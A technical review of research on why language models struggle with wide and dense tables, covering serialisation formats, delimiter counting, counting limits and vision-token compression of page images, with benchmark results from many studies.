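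If relational locality matters, JSON should help with wide tables because it repeats the column names in every row, next to their values. Results from Xing and colleagues partly test this on stronger models. JSON helped GPT-5-Chat and DeepSeek-V3, mainly, they think, because it makes values easier to match to columns in long tables. The format mattered much less for the reasoning models GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, though they still did worse with HTML than with the other formats. The researchers also found that shuffling the columns of MMTU's tables lowered scores more than shuffling the rows, although neither change should affect the answers.

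### Predicting from many columns

*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, August 2026) tested prediction rather than lookup, so it does not contradict this as directly as it first seems to. The model received a table of examples with known labels, such as measurements from people with and without Parkinson's disease, and had to work out the labels of new rows. The paper found that having more columns badly hurt a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, and that the CSV format was not to blame.

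The model had to do this in a single reply, without tools or code. Garnelo and Czarnecki compared it with eight standard statistical methods, such as logistic regression and *nearest neighbours*, which gives a new row the label of the most similar known rows. They reported a normalised score:

score = (accuracy − accuracy of always guessing the most common label) / (accuracy of the best standard method − accuracy of always guessing the most common label)

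If always guessing the most common label gives 60% accuracy and the best standard method gives 90%, a model with 75% accuracy scores 0.5.

Garnelo and Czarnecki first checked whether Claude had already memorised the datasets, many of which have appeared in textbooks for decades. They removed every example of one class from the training data and asked for predictions on those rows. A method that learns only from the data it is given can't predict a label missing from that data, so all eight standard methods scored zero. Claude predicted the missing labels almost perfectly for two famous datasets, on breast cancer and iris flowers. Garnelo and Czarnecki dropped the datasets that Claude had memorised and those on which no method could learn anything, leaving 11 of the original 19.

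They then tested five common explanations for why language models do badly at this task:

| Possible cause | What they changed | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The classes overlap too much | Moved one class away from the other in five steps | Improved only slightly |
| CSV text hides the columns | Added the correct label as one more column | At or near full marks at most widths |
| Long decimals become awkward tokens | Rounded numbers to 1, 4 or 8 decimal places | No effect |
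| Too many rows to label at once | Asked for all, half or a quarter of the rows per query | Scores of 0.42, 0.41 and 0.41 |
| Too many columns | Combined the columns into different numbers of new ones | Score fell as columns were added |

The first result is surprising because fully separated classes should be easy to tell apart. All the standard methods did so, but Claude closed only about 40% of the gap between the accuracy of always guessing the most common label and full accuracy.

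Testing the effect of width fairly was harder, because a table with more columns usually contains different information too. Garnelo and Czarnecki used *random projections* to deal with this. If a row has the original values x₁ to x_D, each new column j is a weighted sum with random weights r:

zⱼ = r₁ⱼx₁ + r₂ⱼx₂ + … + r_Djx_D

The experiment used versions of each dataset with 1, 2, 4, 8 and more new columns, up to the original number. Each extra column preserves a little more of the original information, so a good method's score should rise or at least hold steady, as it did for all eight standard methods. Claude's score fell by an average of 0.009 per added column, and with about 16 or more columns it did no better on most datasets than guessing the most common label.

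A second version of the test added columns while keeping the information fixed. It started with simple patterns of points in two dimensions and expanded them to as many as 64 columns, each a mixture of the original two. The standard methods again held steady or improved, while Claude's score again fell quickly.

The cause of these failures is still unclear. With two columns, Claude's predictions matched those of a *Gaussian process*, a method that gives nearby points similar labels, 91.6% of the time. On the real datasets, which had more columns, none of 252 versions of standard methods matched Claude's predictions more than 64.8% of the time. Adding random errors to those methods barely improved the match, so Claude was not simply using a familiar method and guessing more often as the table grew.

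When Claude had to explain the rule behind its predictions for 20 two-dimensional patterns, its explanations failed to match the data for 14 of them. In four of those 14, its predictions were still mostly right. A sensible-sounding explanation is therefore weak evidence that the model has read a table correctly.

### Why both results can hold

Predicting a label takes much more of the table than looking up a value. To look up one value in a row-major table of 4 rows and 64 columns, a model needs the header line and one row, or 128 entries, most of which only help it find the right position. Sonar, one of the prediction datasets, has 208 rows and 60 columns. With four fifths of the rows as training examples, the model has nearly 10,000 values to learn from, any of which might matter for the prediction.

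A different serialisation can put a header next to its value, which could remove most of the difficulty of a lookup. It could still do little for a prediction that depends on many columns at once, because it can't put 10,000 numbers next to each other. Claude found and copied a single column among 60 but could not combine the columns to make a prediction.

The models also differ. Ma and colleagues tested models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, while Garnelo and Czarnecki tested Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model in early 2026. A 3-billion-parameter model may fail at a lookup that is easy for Claude. Garnelo and Czarnecki also tested Qwen3-235B, but only on the two-dimensional patterns, so the evidence for the collapse comes only from Claude.

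Their test of the CSV format was also narrower than it may sound. The column that Claude had to copy held whole-number labels, which would stand out in a row of long decimals, so Claude may have found it without counting positions. And they never wrote the tables column by column. Prediction involves comparing values of the same feature across many rows. Row-major text scatters those values, so a column-major format might still help somewhat. Repeating the projection test in both formats would show whether it does.

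The lookup results apply to a company that reads invoices or financial statements. A wide statement may cause trouble because of how the software writes it out, which is fairly easy to change. The prediction results are a reason to avoid a different use, such as pasting a table of past customers into a prompt and asking which new ones will pay late. A model that can run code can avoid both problems by querying the table directly for lookups and using a standard statistical method for predictions. Ma and colleagues recommend database queries for exact lookups wherever possible.

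### How much the markup matters

Software can also write the same rows in different markup languages, such as HTML, Markdown or LaTeX. In *Table Meets LLM*, an early study of this choice first released in 2023, Sui and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simple tasks such as counting rows and looking up cells. Microsoft's blog post about the study, *Improving LLM understanding of structured data and exploring advanced prompting methods*, reports that formats such as CSV did 6.76% worse than HTML. The best overall accuracy across seven tasks was only 65.43%.

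Later benchmarks found smaller and less consistent differences between formats. *LongTableBench* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested 52 models on 850 questions about tables of up to 128,000 tokens, presenting each question in seven formats. *LTEM* (Kim, Kang and Jung, 2026) compared six formats on five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 1,089 small synthetic tables and 515 real tables with nested headers from HiTab.

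The first three columns of scores below come from LongTableBench and measure how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one. The last two are averages over the five models in LTEM and count only exact matches, so the two sets of scores are not comparable with each other:

| Format | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Small synthetic tables | HiTab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown | 67.4 | 67.9 | 58.7 | 81.0 | 28.5 |
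| HTML | 64.4 | 67.8 | 57.7 | 81.2 | 29.5 |
| CSV | 66.2 | 65.3 | 58.4 | 80.8 | 26.6 |
| LaTeX | 65.9 | 65.8 | 57.3 | 77.7 | 29.2 |
| SQL | 65.6 | 66.6 | 59.0 | – | – |
| XML | 61.0 | 64.2 | 58.2 | – | – |
| JSON | 58.7 | 61.3 | 58.1 | – | – |

Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores hardly changed with format, while GPT-4o scored almost 9 points lower with JSON than with Markdown. GPT-4o's result fits poorly with relational locality, since JSON helped some models in MMTU. The questions in LongTableBench often require filtering or combining many rows, so having a label beside each value may help less there. JSON also tends to be long, and every strong model scored lower on longer inputs. GPT-4o's average fell from 78.6 on tables of about 8,000 tokens to 54.9 on tables of about 128,000.

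Small models' scores varied more between formats. Phi-4-mini, for example, scored 19.9 with JSON and 13.6 with CSV. Training on tables did not reliably help, and Li and colleagues note that models specialised for tables were unexpectedly sensitive to format.

On the small synthetic tables in LTEM, five of the six formats scored within half a point of each other. LaTeX was clearly worse, largely because Qwen3-235B often failed with it. On HiTab, LaTeX ranked second instead of last. Scores on HiTab were low partly because the marking was strict. When Kim and colleagues compared only the numbers, about half the answers were correct.

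Neither benchmark provides much evidence about wide tables. LongTableBench makes its single tables longer by adding rows. The synthetic tables in LTEM averaged between 3 and 12 columns, depending on their complexity. Kim and colleagues also kept only questions that two small models had answered correctly. This filter helps remove faulty questions, but it also removes many hard ones where the format could make a difference.

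The sixth format in that comparison, LTEM, was new to the models. It extends Markdown with symbols for merged cells. Given a one-paragraph guide, the models read it as accurately as HTML, at 81.3%, but they had more trouble writing it. When they had to build a table from a description, 76.2% of their HTML tables closely matched the original, compared with 25.8% of their LTEM tables. The same gap between reading and writing appeared with TOON.

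Markup matters more when a question is about the table's structure. *TableEval* (2025) found that GPT-4o and two other models scored only about 2 points higher overall with HTML or LaTeX than with Markdown, but they scored roughly twice as high at detecting merged cells with HTML as with Markdown. *TABVERSE* (2026) ran tasks like those in *Table Meets LLM* on newer open models. Qwen3-30B-A3B looked up 44.7% of cells correctly in HTML and 28.9% in Markdown, and counted the columns correctly 89.8% of the time in HTML and 44.4% in Markdown.

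However, HTML's tags use extra tokens, which cost money. *TeleTables* (2026), a benchmark of tables from telecommunications documents, found that HTML gave the best results for most models, but Markdown came close with 42% fewer tokens. Llama models did slightly better with Markdown.

HTML can also cause a very large drop in accuracy. Wang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 tables with nested headers and merged cells and asked for cells by row and column number. The model found 72.4% of them in Markdown and 9.6% in HTML. When the question instead described the cell by meaning, it found about 85% in either format on the same kind of table. On plain tables without merged cells, it located cells by number slightly better in HTML than in Markdown.

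The failure therefore occurred only with questions about position in HTML tables with merged cells. One likely reason is that HTML writes a merged cell only once, with a note of how many columns or rows it covers, while Markdown has no way to merge cells. The fourth entry in an HTML row may be in the sixth column of the table, so a model that just counts entries will return the wrong cell.

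## How a model finds a cell, and what happens when its counting fails

In *How Do Language Models Understand Tables?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of five open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and concluded that the models locate a cell by counting delimiters. Other researchers have found that language models can count repeated symbols only up to a limit. If models count delimiters the same way, that limit could explain why some of them fail on wide tables.

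The test tables had 4 to 20 rows and 4 to 20 columns, written in Markdown with a pipe between cells. Each question named one row and one column. Here is a shortened version of one table:

```
role | genre | element | fabric
scientist | documentary | Light | Denim
writer | sport | Thunder | Suede
director | epic | Dust | Velvet
```

If the question asks for the director's element, the answer is "Dust". Most of the analysis covers Qwen3-4B, which answered 90.0% of 500 such questions correctly. The other models' accuracy ranged from 38.8% for Qwen3-0.6B to 98.0% for Qwen2.5-32B.

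### Three stages of a lookup

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and updates that list in a series of *layers*. Inside each layer, components called *attention heads* bring in information from earlier tokens.

To find out which layers and tokens matter, Zhang and colleagues used *activation patching*. They ran the model on two versions of a question, such as one about the director's element and one about the director's fabric. Then they copied some of the internal numbers from one run into the other and measured how far the answer changed:

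effect = (D_patched − D_altered) / (D_original − D_altered)

D measures how strongly the model prefers the answer to the original question over the answer to the altered one. An effect of 0 means the copied numbers made no difference. An effect of 1 means they fully restored the model's preference for the original answer.

In the early layers (1 to 16), the model matches the question to the table's headers. Most of the patching effect came from the question's words for the row and column. In nearly every case, the model's internal representation of "director" in the question was closer to the matching row header than to any other.

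The researchers then used *ablation*, which means switching off part of a model to test whether the model needs it. They removed the 20 heads that most strongly connect the row named in the question to its header in the table, and accuracy fell from 94.4% to 5.2%. In 29.4% of cases, the model gave a value from the right column but the wrong row. Removing the 20 equivalent heads for columns lowered accuracy by only 6.6 points, less than the 13.8-point drop from removing 20 random heads. So the model needs to match names to find the row, but it seems to find the column in some other way.

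In the middle layers (17 to 23), the patching effect moves from the question to the target cell. To test whether the model tracks positions there, the researchers trained *linear probes*, simple formulas that predict a quantity from a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

At layer 17, the column probe reached an R² of 0.954 and the row probe 0.809, where R² is the share of the variation in position that the probe explains. The column estimate rose along each line of the table and reset to zero at the start of the next.

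These R² values still leave room for sizeable errors. In a table with 20 columns, an R² of 0.954 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.2 columns, and in a table with 20 rows, 0.809 corresponds to about 2.5 rows. The model may hold the exact position in a form that a linear probe can't read. But the errors also grew with table size, as one would expect if the mechanism works less well on large tables.

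In the late layers (24 onwards), changing the model's activations at the table's tokens no longer affects the answer, because the model has already picked out the value. It then passes the value to the end of the prompt, where it writes the answer. Three attention heads in these layers attended strongly to the target cell in over 70% of the samples.

The model appears to use the same mechanism when a question asks for several cells. Removing the same 20 row heads cut accuracy on questions about several rows from 81.8% to 0.4%.

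The two Llama models worked somewhat differently. Patching the table's tokens had almost no effect on these models, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that heads at the end of the prompt fetch the value directly. The detailed account above therefore applies mainly to Qwen models.

### Testing whether the model counts delimiters

The position appears first at the pipes, which is evidence that the model counts. Probes that read the pipes predicted the position with an R² above 0.95 in the earliest layers, while probes that read the cells' contents did as well only after about layer 15. This suggests that the model works out the position at the pipe and then passes it on to the cell.

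Patching supports the same order. The researchers swapped columns or rows in the table, then copied in the output of 20 heads from the original run. The effect was 0.958 for columns and 0.527 for rows with the heads that best encode position at the delimiters, but 0.025 and 0.006 with the heads that best encode it at the cells.

The most direct test added material to the row that contained the answer. Without any additions, Qwen3-4B scored 72.6% in this test, lower than in the main one. The table shows its accuracy with additions:

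| Added to the row | Before the target cell | After the target cell |
|---|---|---|
| Extra pipes | 26.2% | 68.8% |
| Random characters of equal token length | 66.5% | 68.0% |

Making the row longer did little harm, but adding pipes before the target cell did a lot. The model therefore depends much more on the number of delimiters than on the cell's distance from the start of the row.

An extra pipe shifts every later cell in the row to the right, so an ordinary program reading the table would also return the wrong value. The model's error therefore does not show that it counts badly. The same shift can occur when software writes the amount 1,250 into a CSV file without quotation marks, because the comma inside the number looks like the end of a cell.

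The model may not have relied only on counting, because each column held words from a single category. It could recognise "Velvet" as a fabric without knowing which column the word was in, which may be why it still answered 26.2% of the questions after the extra pipes were added. This would not work in a table of weekly payments, because every column contains the same kind of number.

Zhang and colleagues found similar position signals in CSV, where the delimiter is a comma, and in HTML, where it is a closing tag. They could also move the model's focus by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal state at the column header. Trying to move it four columns to the right had an effect of 1.079, but trying to move it one column had an effect of only 0.197, so this control was far from exact.

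### Row and column features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found signs of a similar position system in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* mainly studies how the model predicts where lines will break in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters are already on the line. The researchers split the model's internal activity into *features*, patterns that each respond to some property of the text.

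In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to 20 synthetic Markdown tables. They found one family of features that respond to particular row numbers and another that respond to particular column numbers. Both families are active on the separators between cells, which fits the idea that models track position there. But they did not test whether Claude uses these features to look up values.

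In their main task, ten features together cover positions from 1 to 150 characters along a line, and each responds to a wider range than the one before. The model represented column numbers in larger tables with a similar geometry. If the column features also widen, the model would distinguish column 40 from column 41 less reliably than column 4 from column 5.

The researchers also disrupted the count on purpose by inserting "@@", a marker that programming tools use in lists of code changes, into ordinary text without changing the length of the line. Some of the heads that normally attend to the start of the line now also attended to the marker, and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly. Of the 180 character pairs they tried, few caused serious disruption, and most of those were related to code or delimiters.

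### How far models can count

Dai and Fan's *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026) tested how far 126 model variants could count without tools. Each was given lists such as "a, a, a, a" and asked how many items each contained.

The measure *Stable Counting Capacity* comes from a search that starts with lists of about 32 items. At each stage, the model gets 16 lists whose lengths vary randomly by up to 20% around a central length L. If its average error is below 5% of L, the lists get longer. If not, the search narrows the range between the longest length that passed and the shortest that failed.

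Every variant had a counting limit far below the amount of text the model could accept. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, counted correctly up to its limit and then suddenly gave answers such as 500, 1,000 or 2,000. Across all the models, 500 was the most common wrong answer. About 5% of outputs contained no valid single number, but the other wrong answers gave no sign of the error.

In a later version of the study, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) used a stricter test, asking for a count at every length in turn and accepting only exact answers. The limit is now the length at which a model starts to be wrong more than half the time. Across 205 models, the median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627.

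The drop is a competence cliff as defined here. Accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% as the number of items grew by about a tenth of the model's limit. A model with a limit of 100 items would go from mostly right to mostly wrong within about 10 extra items.

Many of the wrong answers were round numbers, but others were off by only a few items or by exactly 100. Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 short in 32 of its 47 errors beyond the limit.

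Newer models don't always count further. With reasoning turned off, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 618, but the later Claude Opus 5 reached only 179. The median counting limit rose from 35 for models released in 2023 to 56 for those released in 2026, while the median amount of text they accept grew about 80-fold.

Models also have trouble counting objects in images. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), both Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped counting dots exactly at about 150, though the uncertainty was large. This may not be the same limit as in text, because images are also constrained by the limited number of vision tokens that represent them.

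### What changes the limit

If models had one general-purpose counter, it shouldn't matter which character separates the items. In fact, changing the delimiter can move the limit a long way. Here are the limits that Dai and Fan measured for six models counting the letter *a*:

| Model | Comma | Pipe | Space | § |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 370 | 97 | 141 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 351 | 295 | 217 | 349 |
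| GPT-5.4 | 189 | 170 | 125 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89 | 76 | 42 | 19 |
| GPT-4.1 | 55 | 62 | 39 | 41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28 | 32 | 11 | 17 |

The comma and the pipe matter most for tables because CSV and Markdown use them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted almost four times as far with commas as with pipes, but the difference was small for most other models. Repeated measurements of the same model can differ by 20 to 30%, so the smaller differences may be noise. Across 16 models and 11 combinations of symbol and delimiter, the model explained 77% of the variation in counting limits, while the combination explained only 6%.

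Token count is not the main reason for these shifts. For one model, the § sign added only a tenth of a token per item but cut capacity by three quarters.

Extra reasoning usually didn't help either. In the May study, reasoning models often used several times as many tokens but improved only slightly or did worse. The later version compared 77 models with reasoning on and off. The median change in the limit was zero, although the typical model produced 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Some models improved, such as DeepSeek-V3.2, whose limit rose from 12 to at least 70.

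Dai and Fan offer a plausible explanation. A model can write down that it has counted 30 items, but in a list of identical letters it has no way to mark which letter was the thirtieth. The same models do much better when each step has its own name. Claude Sonnet 5 has a counting limit of 89, but it could follow a chain of 299 links in which each word pointed to the next. It and two other models also made no mistakes looking up the number beside a given word in lists of up to 1,000 entries.

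This last result shows that a long lookup isn't necessarily hard. The value was next to its label, so the models didn't have to count positions. This is consistent with the earlier finding that small models read wide tables better in column-major text, where each header is next to its values.

### Inside Gemma 3 27B at the limit

Dai and Fan examined Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to see what happens inside a model when it miscounts. It first made an error at 27 items. Soon after, it began to answer 60 whatever the true number was, and later 100.

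A linear readout tracked the true count at four layers while the model answered correctly, and failed at the same point as the model's answers. The correct number's lead over competing numbers also shrank, and in some cases a wrong number ranked higher. So the model hadn't simply computed the right count and then output the wrong number.

The researchers used patching to find where the count was at each stage, copying internal numbers from runs with 1 to 26 items into a run with 10. Replacing the numbers at the repeated letters changed the answer most at around layer 31 of 62. Replacing those at the last token before the answer changed it only in layers above 50. The model apparently builds up the count along the list and later moves it to the end of the prompt. The last two stages in Qwen3-4B follow a similar order, with the position appearing at the delimiters first and the answer reaching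 the end of the prompt later.

The researchers then tried to repair failed runs by setting the readable part of the count to its correct value. This did not reliably restore the right answer, so the linear readout captures only part of what the model needs.

The May paper concluded that the count is lost once the limit is reached. The later version studied six other open models and found that, in most of them, the early layers kept a weaker signal of the true count past the limit. In the last layer, the readout fell as the true count rose. The models still had some information about the size of the list but failed to turn it into an exact answer.

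### From a counting limit to a cliff in wide tables

To find a value in column 40 of a table written row by row, the model has to work out that the header is the 40th entry in the first line and then find the 40th entry in the right row. The count starts again on each line, so the number of columns matters, not the total number of cells. If the model can count only up to some limit K, lookups will succeed up to column K and fail beyond it.

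The model could also lose precision gradually, as the widening features in Claude suggest. The table compares the two possibilities. In the first, the model counts perfectly up to column 25 and never beyond it. In the second, its sense of position has a random error that grows with distance, with a standard deviation of 2% of the column number, and it picks the nearest column:

| Target column | Counter with a limit of 25 | Gradual loss of precision |
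|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 99% |
| 20 | 100% | 79% |
| 25 | 100% | 68% |
| 30 | 0% | 60% |
| 40 | 0% | 47% |

Accuracy drops sharply only if the counter fails, not if it gradually loses precision. The wrong answers should also differ. With a gradual loss of precision, the model would mostly return a value from a neighbouring column, while with a failed counter it could return a value from anywhere in the row.

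A sharp limit is easy to miss if a study reports accuracy only by table width. When the questions cover all columns evenly, a model that can reach only the first K of W columns has an average accuracy of K/W. With a limit of 25, average accuracy is 100% for a 25-column table, 50% for 50 columns and 39% for 64. The average falls gradually even though the model always finds the first 25 columns and never finds the rest. The steady decline that Ma and colleagues measured in Qwen2.5-Coder-3B could therefore come from a sharp limit or from a gradual loss of accuracy across columns.

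A rough check is to set each model's counting limit, from Dai and Fan, beside its score on the MMTU needle tasks, which used tables with at least 50 columns:

| Model | Counting limit | Needle score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 119 | 84.2% |
| o3 | 103 | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 | 101 | 92.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 60 | 93.2% |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 47.0% |
| Mistral Large | 31 | 4.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27 | 16.1% |
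| Qwen2.5-7B | 12 | 0% |

All four models that can count past 50 had needle scores above 84%, and the other four scored below 50%. This is weak evidence that counting limits cause the failures, because the top four are all reasoning models and are stronger at most things. Among those four, needle scores fall as the counting limit rises. GPT-4o's accuracy also fell below 50% at about column 25 of the tables, half its counting limit.

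A model that miscounts letters might still find the right column, because a lookup doesn't require it to compute the column's number. To find column 40, it only has to produce the same internal state at the 40th delimiter in the header and the 40th in the row, and a different state at the neighboring delimiters. If the model's estimate of position drifts in the same way on both lines, the errors could cancel out. The signal that survives in early layers beyond the counting limit might be enough for such a match.

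Real tables also contain varied values that help a model keep its place, unlike a list of identical letters. A reasoning model can write "W1: 410, W2: 385" and continue until it reaches the right week, so it doesn't have to keep the whole count in its internal state. This may be how GPT-5 handles tables with 50 columns. The closest thing in an ordinary document to a list of identical letters is a long run of empty cells or zeros, where the values don't help the model keep its place.

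The varied text in a real table could make silent counting harder. When Dai and Fan mixed the target symbol with other symbols, the six open models gave the exact count only 10% to 48% of the time, even for counts far below their usual limits. Delimiters in a table are similarly mixed with other text, so a model that has to answer immediately might miscount them well before it reaches its measured counting limit.

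None of these studies has shown the whole chain from a counting limit to a failed lookup. Zhang and colleagues looked inside models as they read tables, but their tables had at most 20 columns. Dai and Fan found the sharp drop in counting accuracy but did not test tables. The studies of wide tables measured the models' answers, not what happened inside the models.

An experiment on one open model could test whether counting failures cause lookup failures in tables. It would first measure how many pipe characters the model can count accurately. It would then ask for a cell from each column of 100-column tables filled with random numbers, so that the meaning of a value gives no clue to its column. Padding cells to different lengths would show whether failure depends on the number of columns or the amount of text. If counting is the cause, lookup accuracy should drop sharply near the number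 where counting fails, and a delimiter that lowers one limit should lower the other. The drop should also disappear when each value has its header beside it.

The last step would be to intervene inside the model by copying the position signal from a lookup that works, in a version of the table with labels beside the values, into one that fails. If the model then returned the right cell, and copying an unrelated signal had no effect, a lost position would be the likely cause of the failure. Attempts to repair Gemma's count were unsuccessful, which suggests that the intervention would be difficult.

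A company doesn't need to wait for that experiment, because a model that looks up cells with code doesn't have to count. But the code should read the original file by name, so that the model never has to retype the data. When Dai and Fan asked two models to copy a list of identical items into a tool call, the copies were exact only up to 420 items for one model and 448 for the other. Beyond that, one model left out blocks of items and the other added extra ones.

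## Dense pages read as images

When a model receives a dense table as a page image, some of the text can be lost before the model starts to work out the columns. Software first converts the image into *vision tokens*, each a list of numbers describing part of the page, and the language model reads these instead of text. Most systems limit the number of vision tokens per page. If a page holds more characters than its tokens can represent, the model can't recover them all, and it often fills the gaps with likely text.

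### From a page to vision tokens

*DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) describes these steps for an open model from the company DeepSeek. In one mode, the model fits a page into 1024 × 1024 pixels and cuts it into square patches 16 pixels wide, which gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches. A compression step then merges every 16 patches into one vision token, leaving 256 tokens.

The number of tokens depends on the size of the image, not on how much is printed on it. A short cover letter and a page full of figures both get 256 tokens in this mode.

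Some other models cut a large page into tiles and encode each tile separately, or process the image at its original size, so a bigger image gets more tokens. But designers usually set a maximum. *MonkeyOCRv2* (2026), for example, trained two of its image encoders with a limit of about one million pixels. An A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch has almost nine million, so software would have to shrink it first.

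A simple inequality shows why a fixed number of tokens must fail at some point. Suppose each of T tokens can reliably carry b bits of information, and each of N characters contains u bits that the model could not have predicted from the rest of the text. The model can recover the whole page only if

N × u ≤ T × b

Adding characters raises the left side and leaves the right side unchanged. A random digit has a u of 3.3 bits, while a letter in ordinary prose has a much lower u because the surrounding words make it predictable.

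In principle, b could be very large, because a token made of about a thousand 16-bit numbers has room for 2,000 characters of plain text. Real models fail long before that, so the practical limit is how much the encoder has learned to store and the language model has learned to read back. Researchers have to find that limit by testing.

### Three phases as a page gets denser

Zhuang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?*, measured how accurately DeepSeek-OCR transcribes synthetic pages. They cut six kinds of text, including a novel, a legal text and letters, into blocks and joined random blocks into passages of different lengths. They turned each passage into a roughly square image and had the model transcribe it at four resolutions. They measured error by edit distance, which runs from 0 for a perfect copy to 1 for a completely wrong one.

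Shuffling the blocks was meant to stop the model from guessing the text from its context. But each block of the novel was a quarter of a chapter, so almost every word kept its usual neighbours and the model still had plenty of context to guess from.

As the text got longer, the results went through three phases. In the stable phase, the error stayed near zero. In the instability phase, pages of the same length could have almost no errors or a lot of them. In the collapse phase, the error jumped above 0.6. At higher resolutions, which use more tokens, the collapse began at longer text lengths.

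Zhuang and colleagues suspected that the unstable phase depends on where the patch boundaries fall, since a boundary can cut a character in two. They shifted the failed pages a few pixels at a time and kept the best result. For nearly all pages in the unstable phase, at least one position brought the error below 0.05. For pages in the collapse phase, the error stayed high at every position.

So the unstable pages still contained enough information to be read correctly. But picking the best of dozens of attempts requires knowing the right answer, which a company reading a new invoice doesn't have. Any change that varied the output at random would also have produced some better attempts, so the test is only moderate evidence that patch boundaries are the cause.

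A second experiment tested whether the collapse happens only because the letters become too small. The researchers pasted 150 short texts (under 5,000 characters) and 150 long ones (over 15,000) onto canvases of the same size, so that all the letters shrank equally. The model read the short texts better but still failed on the long ones.

This rules out letter size as the whole explanation. But a token over the printed area of a short page covers as many characters as one over a long page, so the experiment doesn't show that individual tokens were overloaded. The limit may apply to the whole page, because the encoder can spread information to tokens over blank areas. The language model may also have failed to track its position in the longer transcript, although that alone would not explain why higher resolutions helped.

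### A scaling law for the collapse

Zhuang and colleagues combined these results into a formula that predicts when a page will fail. It uses two quantities. The first is the *token load* G, the number of characters N divided by the number of vision tokens T:

G = N / T

The second is the *visual density* V, the number of lines of text that fit into the height of one patch:

V = (S / R) × √(N(w + c) / (A(h + l)))

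S is the width of a patch and R the width of the resized image, both in pixels. A character is w pixels wide and h pixels high, with gaps of c between characters and l between lines. A is the image's width divided by its height. The two quantities give a difficulty score Z, which determines the probability P that the model collapses on the page:

Z = Z₀ + a log V + α log G

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Z))

The baseline Z₀ differs for each resolution, while a = 2.91 and α = 5.53 are the same for all. The average error is 0.03 on pages the model reads successfully and 0.79 on collapsed pages, so the expected error is 0.03(1 − P) + 0.79P. Zhuang and colleagues place the end of the stable phase at an expected error of 0.1, where Z = −2.3, and the start of the collapse phase at 0.7, where Z = 2.0.

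These two points are 4.3 apart. If V stays the same, the text has to grow by a factor of e^(4.3/5.53), or about 2.2, to get from the first to the second. A model that begins to struggle at 4,000 characters would then collapse at about 8,700.

But V doesn't stay the same when someone fits more text onto a page, because the lines shrink too. V grows with the square root of N, which raises the effective exponent from 5.53 to 5.53 + 2.91/2 = 6.99. The factor is then only about 1.85, and the same model would collapse at about 7,400 characters. The formula predicts the following for this example:

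| Characters on the page | Chance of collapse | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1% | 0.04 |
| 4,000 | 9% | 0.10 |
| 5,000 | 32% | 0.28 |
| 6,000 | 63% | 0.51 |
| 7,000 | 83% | 0.66 |
| 8,000 | 93% | 0.73 |

The average error rises fairly smoothly as pages get denser, but the reading of a single page is usually either nearly right or mostly wrong. If a supplier's statements grow from 4,000 to 6,000 characters, a model that rarely failed on them could start to fail often.

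The formula is safer to use for such ratios than for absolute lengths. With the published value of Z₀ at 1024 pixels, it predicts that pages would stay stable up to hundreds of thousands of characters, although the experiment's long texts began at 15,000. A company would have to measure where its own model starts to fail and calculate from there.

The same a and α also fitted results from two other models, InternVL3.5-8B and a Qwen2.5-VL model, when the researchers fixed the image size and adjusted only Z₀. When they let the Qwen model use more tokens for larger images, its error did not rise noticeably with length. This is consistent with the formula, because the load on each token stayed about the same.

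### How far text can be compressed

DeepSeek's own test measured compression as the number of text tokens on a page divided by the number of vision tokens. Wei and colleagues ran the model on 100 English pages, once with 64 vision tokens and once with 100:

| Text tokens on the page | Pages | Compression, 64 tokens | Precision | Compression, 100 tokens | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600–700 | 7 | 10.5× | 96.5% | 6.7× | 98.5% |
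| 700–800 | 28 | 11.8× | 93.8% | 7.5× | 97.3% |
| 800–900 | 28 | 13.2× | 83.8% | 8.5× | 96.8% |
| 900–1,000 | 14 | 15.1× | 85.9% | 9.7× | 96.8% |
| 1,000–1,100 | 11 | 16.5× | 79.3% | 10.6× | 91.5% |
| 1,100–1,200 | 8 | 17.7× | 76.4% | 11.3× | 89.8% |
| 1,200–1,300 | 4 | 19.7× | 59.1% | 12.6× | 87.1% |

The model was about 97% precise at up to ten-fold compression and about 60% precise at twenty-fold, though the twenty-fold figure comes from only four pages. Adding 36 vision tokens on those pages raised precision from 59.1% to 87.1%, so having too few tokens caused much of the loss.

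Accuracy depends on more than the compression ratio. At a ratio of about 10.5, the model scored 96.5% on the shortest pages, using 64 vision tokens per page, but 91.5% on longer pages, using 100. Wei and colleagues suggest that longer documents also have more complex layouts.

General-purpose models may tolerate much less compression. Li, Lan and Zhou (2025), in *Text or Pixels?*, hid a number in a long passage, turned the passage into an image and asked the model for the number. They define *text-token tolerance* as the longest passage, in text tokens, on which accuracy stays within three percentage points of the score for plain text. Beyond that length, accuracy fell sharply:

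| Model | Vision tokens | Text-token tolerance | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 783 | 1,272 | 1.6× |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 998 | 1,752 | 1.8× |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1,258 | 2,352 | 1.9× |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 635 | 1,290 | 2.0× |
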